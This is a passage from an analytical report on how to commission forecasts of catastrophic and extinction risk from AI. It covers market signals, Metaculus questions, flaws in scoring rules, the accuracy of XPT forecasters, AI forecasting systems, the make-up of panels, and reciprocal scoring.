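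The formula is much less useful for extinction. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration gave a median of 20% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If all of that risk were extinction, spread evenly over 74 years, it would come to 0.3% a year and raise the real rate by 0.3 percentage points. The sceptics' 0.12% would raise it by about 0.002 points. The gap between the two is roughly the size of one ordinary rate change by a central bank, and government borrowing, inflation worries or a boom in data-centre construction could easily hide it. Slightly higher expected growth would also have the same effect, so we couldn't tell from a rise in rates whether investors expected faster growth or a risk of extinction.

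A low interest rate may only mean that investors haven't thought about the question. A commissioner can reasonably use bond yields to check claims that "the market" expects an economic transformation within a few years, but they are almost useless for estimating the chance that everyone dies.

### The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

An open platform doesn't tie up anyone's money, so it can at least host the question. Metaculus has done so since 2018 in its Ragnarök series, which defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Other questions in the series cover whether the various kinds of catastrophe would go on to cut the population by 95%.

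The AI question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) opened in January 2019 and is due to resolve in June 2101. In December 2024, its 241 forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near-extinction, with a displayed range of 13% to 86%. By August 2025 the forecast had fallen to 22%. Forecasters may have learned something in those eight months, but no one had lost points for being wrong because the question had not resolved.

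Putting the series together gives a rough overall figure. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a 30% chance of a 10% fall in population by 2100, and a 37% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to AI. Multiplying these by the December figure gives

0.30 × 0.37 × 0.45 ≈ 5%

and using the 22% from the following August gives 2.4%. The answer halves because of one input, and the inputs come from different dates and different groups of people. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post that summarises the series, pointed out that the separate risks needn't add up neatly either, since there could be a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a biological one in 2060. The less exciting branches attract few people. Metaculus had only 30 forecasters on whether a catastrophe from some "other risk" would reach 95%, a question scheduled to resolve at the end of 2124.

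These forecasts are still better than nothing, because they are public and anyone can dispute them. But the scoring rule isn't what keeps forecasters honest, because a conditional question can't produce a score if its condition never occurs, and few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2101 to receive their points.

### How platforms can reward the wrong forecast

The rewards are flawed even on questions that do resolve. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rule then used by Good Judgment Open, Foretell and similar sites was not proper. The flaw was worst on questions of the form "Will this happen by a certain date?", which include most questions about disasters.

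Those sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time the question was open, and a question that resolved early counted as much as one that ran its full length. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens two weeks from now, and otherwise the question resolves as No after a year. A forecaster enters *x* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole score. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

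0.1 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *x*²

Lower is better, and the lowest value is at *x* = 74%. Someone who honestly believes 10% should therefore enter 74%.

Sempere and Lawsen also consider a 1% chance that the event happens on the first day of a two-year question. They give the best entry as 99.86%. This seems to be a slip, because the same calculation gives 88%, but even 88% is a serious distortion. They point out that a question about nuclear war opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis would have had this problem in full.

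Weighting each period by the question's planned length fixes this, because a question that ends early then counts for less. The best entry is then 10% again. Metaculus already did this in 2021. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the problem and that its private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. Before using any platform, a commissioner should find out how it currently treats early resolution.

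A proper scoring rule does not ensure honest forecasts if forecasters don't care about scores that arrive much later. On a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years, one top Foretell forecaster commented that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would arrive only when they had probably stopped caring about their Foretell predictions. This favours Yes on any long-running question that could resolve Yes early. Extinction questions favour No, because forecasters don't expect to be around to be scored if the answer is Yes.

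A prize for the top few forecasters gives them a reason to distort their forecasts, because bold forecasts will occasionally score very well. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with 30 ordinary players and one who knew the true probability distribution for every answer. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five forecasts. In the simulations, the incentive to distort a single forecast became much weaker after about ten questions. Organisers can also reduce the incentive by awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores.

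Forecasters can also earn points by copying the crowd. If two people enter 20% and 60% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20. A third person can beat that average without any thought by entering the mean of 40%, which scores 0.16. Either Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was in Metaculus's top 50, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the median on every question. People who do this rarely come back to update, so the crowd's forecast responds more slowly to news.

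For catastrophic questions, the worst fault of competitive platforms may be that they discourage forecasters from explaining their forecasts. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and one had commented on only 0.7%. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes began to require three comments per participant after a first round with little commenting. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time because it was "better for me not to share". The people best able to give reasons thus had an incentive to withhold them, and those reasons are most of what a commissioner can check when the outcome won't be known for decades.

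### Polls against markets

This matters because the best experiment suggests that markets aren't far more accurate than polls. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast geopolitical events by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. The experiment covered 261 events over two seasons. Market prices beat the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for systematic over- or underconfidence.

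The polls had their largest advantage at the beginning of long questions, which is encouraging for anyone who has to forecast far ahead. But the whole tournament lasted two seasons, so even the long questions didn't span decades. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the superforecasters, so the polls didn't win because of a few exceptional forecasters. The experiment shows that a well-run poll can replace a market on questions of ordinary length, but it can't show that either would be accurate about 2100.

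A commissioner who has a market price can keep using it and also ask the traders what they believe. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade and state their beliefs. Combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things that the prices didn't reflect.

### What traders can bet on in late 2026

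Prediction markets have plenty of money, but very little of it goes to AI risk. Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $68 billion in parlays, or bets on several outcomes at once (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence before 2027 had attracted $78,000 from 504 traders by June (Struct, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*), about as much as Kalshi handled every four seconds in the third quarter.

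Polymarket's other AI contracts mostly concern business and politics:

- Whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had attracted $1.82 million, more than 20 times as much as the AGI contract.
- Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had reached $319,365 in November.
- A US AI safety bill before 2027 stood at 27% in April, as listed by Struct.
- A moratorium on AI data centres before 2027 stood at 96.9% the same month, in Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*. Anyone tempted to quote that number should first check which governments count.

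Questions about catastrophe itself appear mainly on platforms without real-money trading. Metaculus has the Ragnarök series and the question about whether the human population will fall below 5,000, and Manifold has many thinly traded questions about AI disasters.

In a market this small, one person can set the price. The OpenAI contract had about $9,100 of liquidity in June, meaning orders waiting for someone to accept them. False information can also move the price. Sempere and Lawsen recount how an apparently fake poll in 2017 put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, a political betting market, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 the next day before closing at 70. Other pollsters could check that claim, but a rumour about what an AI laboratory has seen in a secret test is much harder to verify.

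The law also limits what the American venues can offer. In June, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed rules for contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. The reasons it gives in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) apply to many catastrophes. People with classified knowledge can't legally trade, so the price may not match the real danger. Someone planning an attack could buy No to make the attack look unlikely, and someone who had bought Yes would have a reason to bring it about. The confusion of war also makes it hard to establish what happened. However, the CFTC recognised that a ban can push trading to foreign venues that it can't supervise.

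The CFTC has now approved the final rule, EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*. The rule doesn't automatically ban these contracts. The CFTC has up to 90 days to review one, or longer if the venue agrees, and the contract can stay listed if the CFTC hasn't issued an order by then. But the CFTC expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

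The list doesn't name AI disasters, so whether a contract is reviewed depends largely on its wording. A contract on deaths from an accidental AI malfunction might avoid review. One that also counted deaths from AI-assisted terrorism or an AI-run war probably wouldn't, but a commissioner would want that kind of broad wording. A contract limited to the permitted parts would leave out some of the most worrying routes to catastrophe. Other countries have their own limits. In July, France's gambling authority blocked Polymarket's website, a decision that Polymarket (2026) said it would challenge.

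### Matching the question to the venue

A closed panel avoids most of these incentive problems because the organiser pays people when they do the work. The organiser can also require written reasons and make everyone answer every question, so that nobody can choose only the easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group according to its joint score, so that members gain by sharing what they know. Joint scoring is much easier with a fixed membership. The XPT and LEAP are the main closed panels for AI.

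The organiser's choice of panel members can still determine the answer, and no outsider can profit by correcting it. Panels are also slow. LEAP's ninth survey closed two days before the June order against Anthropic's new models, whereas traders in a market could have responded to the order within minutes. That delay makes panels unsuitable for questions about next month's regulation, though it is acceptable for questions about extinction in 2100.

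| Type of question | Best venue | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves within a year and already trades heavily, such as a major election | Real-money market | Volume, and whether insiders can decide the outcome |
| Resolves within about three years but interests few traders, such as a count of AI incidents | Open platform | How early resolution affects scores, and whether anyone pays for good comments |
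| Settles on war, terrorism or assassination | Open platform, or a closed panel if the details are sensitive | Whether a public forecast could help an attacker |
| Resolves in five to 20 years | Closed panel, with an open platform to track changes | Whether any market price quoted alongside it earned interest |
| Asks how likely a catastrophe is if some indicator happens | Closed panel | Whether each person's branches agree with their overall estimate |
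| Asks whether investors expect explosive growth soon | Long-term real interest rates | What else has moved rates |
| Human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | Closed panel | Who chose the members, and how the answers differ between camps |

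## Choosing the forecasters

In the XPT, the median AI expert's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Nobody has a track record on extinction, but since 2025 a commissioner choosing between such groups has been able to compare how the same forecasters did on shorter-term questions.

### How accurate the XPT forecasters were

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants made these forecasts between June and October 2022, and the answers were known by mid-2025. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

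Superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. So forecasting skill is real and worth selecting for, and both superforecasters and experts had it.

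Individually, they still failed to beat two rules that require no skill: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Even the median didn't beat extending the trend, and the evidence that it beat predicting no change is weak.

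The gain from taking a median was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. A commissioner with a limited budget will therefore probably gain more from recruiting several competent people than from worrying about which kind to recruit. It also takes little effort to calculate the forecasts from both simple rules for every indicator and ask forecasters to explain why theirs differ. The rules don't help with forecasting the catastrophe itself, because "no change" always gives it a probability of zero.

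### Underestimating AI

The largest forecasting errors were on AI. Three of the measures in the table are benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
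| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better in every row, but the four results aren't independent. One surprise, the speed at which language models improved, explains most of them. If they count as a single observation, the odds are only about three to one in favour of the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

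The experts also expected faster progress on climate technology than superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts did better on AI mainly because they expected more from technology in general, rather than because they understood AI better.

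More recent evidence suggests that AI differs from other forecasting topics. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

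Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction and did fairly well in Todd's comparison, but that isn't a good reason to fill a panel with them. They profit from optimism, and in a boom the most optimistic group tends to look like the best forecasters. They may also have seen results that nobody else had, which would help them forecast next year's benchmarks but not the end of the century.

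AI experts therefore deserve more weight than superforecasters on questions about how soon AI will be able to do something. Alexander also concludes from the record that the experts did better, and counts many safety advocates among them.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run worry

The most accurate participants did not agree about the long run. The Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

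Neither side can therefore use overall forecasting accuracy to support its view of extinction risk. The best forecasters in this sample were no more sceptical of the risk than the worst. The experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, but the benchmarks measured capability rather than harm, so those results don't support the worried side either.

But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because 38 questions measure skill rather crudely. Suppose participants' scores correlate with their real ability at only 0.5 (an invented figure). If ability correlated with worry about AI at 0.3, the expected correlation between scores and worry would be 0.15. Chance alone often produces correlations nearly that large in a sample of 169 people, so the researchers could easily miss the relationship.

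There are other reasons for caution. Nearly everyone in the tournament was a good forecaster, which makes the effect of skill harder to see. The questions also came in related groups, so someone who was right about language models scored well on several at once. None of the questions ran for more than about three years. The next batch resolves in 2030, and the Institute plans to use it to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about existential risk.

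For now, commissioners have no good evidence for giving some competent forecasters more weight than others on the ultimate question, so commissioners shouldn't reweight a panel by short-run scores and present the resulting forecast as more reliable.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts

Only a few studies have followed forecasts for decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The Brier score of 0.07 that Sempere cites comes from this study. The forecasts covered the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, both of which are rare.

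Experts forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where expertise gave no advantage in the short run. This suggests a rough test. If experts on a subject already beat generalists over two or three years, their advantage may last longer. AI experts pass this test on the speed of AI progress, but nobody can apply it to extinction.

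I would not rely heavily on this comparison. Few countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, so the result depends on a handful of cases. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas AI changes very quickly.

### Picking people without waiting for outcomes

The Good Judgment Project, a research programme, identified the first superforecasters by recruiting thousands of people, asking them more than 100 questions over about nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Few commissioners can do that. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 quicker measures and sorts them into five kinds. The table lists the five kinds roughly in order of how closely they track forecasting skill, with the main drawback of each for work on catastrophic risk.

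| Kind of measure | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier score, adjusted for how hard the questions were | Needs many resolved questions |
| Agreement with peers | Squared distance from the group's average forecast | Rewards people who share the group's mistakes |
| Behaviour | How often and how far someone revises | Reveals little when there is no news to react to |
| Psychological tests | Number series, logic puzzles, open-mindedness | Says nothing about knowledge of the risk |
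| Expertise | Degrees, publications, knowledge quizzes | Has the weakest link with accuracy |

Agreement with other people's forecasts can be a less noisy measure of skill than accuracy against the outcome. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and a good forecaster says 20% while a poor one says 40%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, and the good forecaster does better because lower scores are better. If it does happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, and the poor forecaster does better. Scoring against the outcome therefore ranks the poor forecaster higher one time in five. If the group's average forecast is 22%, scoring against that average ranks the good forecaster higher every time, and it can be done before the outcome is known.

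*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found, in simulations and in a study of 894 people, that scores based on peers' forecasts measured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on actual outcomes.

Selecting forecasters by how closely they agree with the group fails when the whole group is wrong. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. Someone who had said 30% would have looked like a poor forecaster for three years, then earned a better Brier score than the group (0.49 against 0.95). Since forecasters tend to underestimate AI, a panel of people who agree with them will probably underestimate it too.

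Updating behaviour is harder to fake. Atanasov's earlier research found that better forecasters revise often and in small steps, while weaker ones tend to leave a forecast alone or make large jumps. A commissioner can observe this in a few weeks if there is enough news about the trial questions. Consistency between someone's overall estimate and their conditional forecasts is also useful, and is the only one of these signals that applies directly to extinction forecasts.

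Researchers validated all these measures against accuracy on short-run questions, which in the XPT had no visible relationship with views about 2100. The measures are good for screening out people who can't handle probabilities, but they can't rank the people who remain. Expertise ranks low among them, and a degree may not predict who will forecast an election well, but a panel on engineered pandemics still needs somebody who knows how hard it is to engineer one.

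### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are the newest candidates for a forecasting panel. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares them with superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices and conflict records, and on questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

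Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, objected within weeks. *Not So Fast*, its response, points out that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Institute compares them with the human forecasters using a statistical adjustment that it admits gets less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, although experiments show that teams do better. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

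The more serious objection is that the models may be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench entrants with those prices. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 had done worse than the market price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between these two on these questions therefore means that both are about as good as the market. Someone commissioning forecasts about catastrophe has no trustworthy market price to give them.

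Metaculus's FutureEval contest avoids most of these problems. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus gave ten professional forecasters three days for each of 99 questions, let them discuss their reasoning, and hid their forecasts from the bots. The score compares the probabilities the bot team and the professional team gave to the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots' probability for the correct answer was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

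| Round | Top bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Good Judgment cited this contest as one that the professionals kept winning by a large margin. That was fair until mid-2025, but not for either round in 2026. The best individuals still have an edge. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

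On ordinary short-run questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters and much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute AI forecast of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7%, while a rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement suggests that the systems are competent, but it doesn't show that any of these forecasts about 2040 is right.

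Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which indicator work depends on, than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) thought the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters. If AI systems catch up, they could be very useful, because ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations, more than any human panel will forecast.

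### Why backtests flatter

Companies often advertise an AI forecaster with a backtest, in which the system answers old questions using only information from before the answers were known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why backtests tend to overstate a forecaster's accuracy.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. One test set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could not resolve No until 2036, so its inclusion revealed that the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another set.

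Search tools can also leak later information, even when the results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricting the results to January to September 2024. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. A model's official training cutoff is also unreliable, since some models contain information about later events.

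A developer can also score well by gambling on linked questions. If many questions depend on the same election, a system that assumes one winner throughout has an even chance of a very high score. The AI questions in the XPT were similarly linked, so a system that simply assumed rapid progress would have done very well on them.

Backtests are useless for extinction because a system that always forecasts 0% gets a perfect score. A commissioner should ask for results on questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts, and for a comparison with the market price where there was one.

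### A recommended mix

For a panel of about 30 people, a reasonable starting point is 12 AI experts, 12 generalists with good forecasting records, and six specialists in subjects such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons and emergency government. These numbers are a matter of judgement. The first two groups are the same size because they were equally accurate overall and made their worst mistakes on different subjects. The specialists are there because AI researchers have no special knowledge of how hard it would be to kill everyone or how well society would respond.

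Each group should include people with high and low estimates of the risk. Otherwise, the choice of members can determine the result. Suppose 16 members of a 31-person panel put the risk at 20% and the other 15 put it at 0.12%, the medians of the two camps in the adversarial collaboration. The panel's median is 20%. If a sceptic replaces one worried member, it falls to 0.12%. The commissioner should therefore publish each camp's median as well as the overall figure, and say who invited the forecasters.

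Before the main exercise, everyone should answer 30 or 40 short-run questions, including some about AI, and give a few conditional forecasts. The commissioner can use the results to drop people who are clearly careless or inconsistent, but shouldn't drop anyone for disagreeing with the group.

The weights should depend on the question. For indicators of AI progress that resolve within about three years, the experts' median could count twice as much as the generalists', since the experts have been less wrong. For the ultimate question, every forecaster should count equally, because there is no track record to justify unequal weights.

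AI systems should forecast separately from the panel. They can forecast every near-term indicator each week, which people won't do, and the commissioner can use a large change in their forecasts as a signal to ask the panel again. Two or three good systems are enough. In the summer FutureEval round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. The panel should enter its own forecasts before seeing those of the AI systems, so that any agreement isn't due to the panel copying them. The AI systems' answers on extinction can go in a separate column, with a note that their developers have an interest in the result.

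Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons, and this layout is worth copying. But the forecasts come from different dates, so a commissioner who wants to compare people with AI systems should collect both sets of forecasts in the same week.

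## Scoring forecasts whose outcome will come too late

If a commissioner pays every panel member a flat fee, a two-minute guess earns as much as a week of research, though many members would do their best anyway. A proper scoring rule gives them a financial reason to do the research, but only if the outcome arrives in time to score their forecasts.

Economists call the problem of rewarding honest answers without an outcome to check them against "information elicitation without verification". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 proposed solutions. They use intersubjective scoring, which rewards forecasters according to other people's judgements instead of the event. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and participants can't follow most of the rules.

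Some evidence suggests that such rewards are better than none. In an experiment Lehmann describes, people guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one. Each unpaid task they did let them draw a marble from the true box, which helped them guess. People betting on the real answer did the most tasks, people whose pay depended on other participants' choices did fewer, and people on a flat fee did the fewest. The extra work made their guesses more accurate.

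The simplest intersubjective rule pays two people if their answers match, but this discourages them from using knowledge the other may not share. For example, if two people label the same photograph and one recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts the other will, that person's safe answer is "lynx".

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, try to keep the convenience of matching while giving people a reason to use their knowledge. Their method has four steps:

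1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Members of each team research the question and share what they find with their teammates.
3. Each member predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser works out both medians and pays each member more the closer their forecast was to the other team's median, measured by squared distance.

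If a member enters 3% for some catastrophe and the other team's median is 5%, the squared distance is 0.02² = 0.0004. The member can learn this the same day, even if the question is about 2100. The hope is that people who trust the other team to be skilled and hard-working will expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best prediction of that median will be their own best estimate of the truth.

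Whether this works depends on what the forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can enter zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

There are three equilibria, meaning sets of answers where no one can do better by changing only their own answer. If Anna and Bob enter zero, Charlie wins only by entering zero too, and the same is true of 100 million and 500 million. The rule therefore rewards three lazy people as well as three careful ones, and the organiser can't tell them apart because nobody knows the right answer.

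Three assumptions remove the bad equilibria. Anna always does the serious work, and the prize is big enough to be worth the effort. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group is like Anna, though they needn't know who. Everyone believes that serious work would lead them all to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then can't win by answering zero or 100 million, so they do the work too.

This argument is weaker for the version that Karger and colleagues recommend. In the example, one honest person can spoil the prize for everyone else, but one person has little influence on a team's median. If 11 members of a 12-person team enter zero, the median is zero whatever the twelfth enters, and anyone on the other team who expects this should also enter zero. Forecasters therefore have to believe that most of the other team is working hard.

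The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is even less safe for AI. Eight weeks of study and argument in the adversarial collaboration hardly narrowed the gap between the two camps. Karger and colleagues also give a more formal model, in which a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. With the weights written so that they add up to one, the best entry is

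entry = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

where *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. In the model, everybody's information is unbiased, so the two estimates are the same and a larger prize simply buys more effort. But suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% and expects the others to average 2%. If *π* is three times *α*, the best entry is 6.5%. Doubling the prize lowers it to about 4.6%. When people know that they disagree, a larger prize also buys more conformity.

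### Four ways it can fail

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from their honest best estimates, and suggest remedies for each.

Forecasters who expect the other team to be biased may copy the bias. Karger and colleagues would prevent this by recruiting only people with excellent records, whom everyone can expect to be well calibrated. That is reasonable for most subjects, but superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and other forecasters now know it. Forecasters who expect another underestimate will earn more by entering a figure they themselves think is too low.

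Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if nobody on the other team will have seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 28% for a team of 12. If the information is an unpublished result from an AI company, each outsider's chance of finding it may be close to zero, and a larger team won't help much.

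To discourage laziness, the organiser can require everyone to contribute visibly to the team's discussion and ask outside judges to award prizes for the most rigorous and original reasoning. This is particularly useful for catastrophic risks, because whoever commissioned the forecasts needs that reasoning anyway.

The last danger is collusion. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the analysis. Keeping membership anonymous, using several teams, or scoring people against randomly chosen opponents makes this harder. However, forecasters may not need to communicate to collude if they all expect one another to use a well-known number, such as the one the XPT has published for extinction from AI.

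### What the experiments tested

The first of Karger and colleagues' two studies tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate than ordinary scoring. In early June 2021, people recruited online answered ten forecasting questions about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed their answers or made impossible forecasts left 1,284 people.

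The researchers had randomly assigned participants to three groups. In two of these, the five most accurate people would each win $100. The researchers measured accuracy in one group against the real outcomes, using a Brier score, and in the other by how close the forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, which was unscored, five people would win $100 by lottery. The table gives errors in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean, and lower is better. That group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its mean.

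| Group | People | Median error (best estimate) | Median error (full distribution) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On people's best estimates, reciprocal and Brier scoring did not differ significantly (*p*-value 0.40), and both did better than no scoring. On the full distribution, for which people also gave the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring (*p*-value 0.03). This matters for catastrophic risks because those forecasts are mainly about the tails. The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of scoring rule. Scoring improved the median best estimate by about 0.2 standard deviations,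 and the superforecasters were better by roughly another 0.35.

Lehmann points out that this study didn't really test reciprocal scoring, because it didn't have two equally skilled groups predict each other's forecasts. Ordinary people predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably expected to be more accurate than themselves, and the superforecasters were trying to predict what would really happen. The target was therefore tied to real outcomes, which it wouldn't be if two teams were guessing each other's views on extinction.

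The second study did use two skilled teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excellent records. Over two weeks in August 2020, they forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The difference between the two forecasts was their estimate of how many lives each option would save.

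The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. This agreement looks encouraging, and later evidence supports part of the ranking. The forecasters expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a later European study also found that such bans did relatively little. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their study was much stricter than most real ones.

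Agreement with published research is also weaker evidence than it seems. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that a forecaster could look up the best paper on the subject and repeat its findings. Two teams that did this would agree with each other and with the experts without adding anything.

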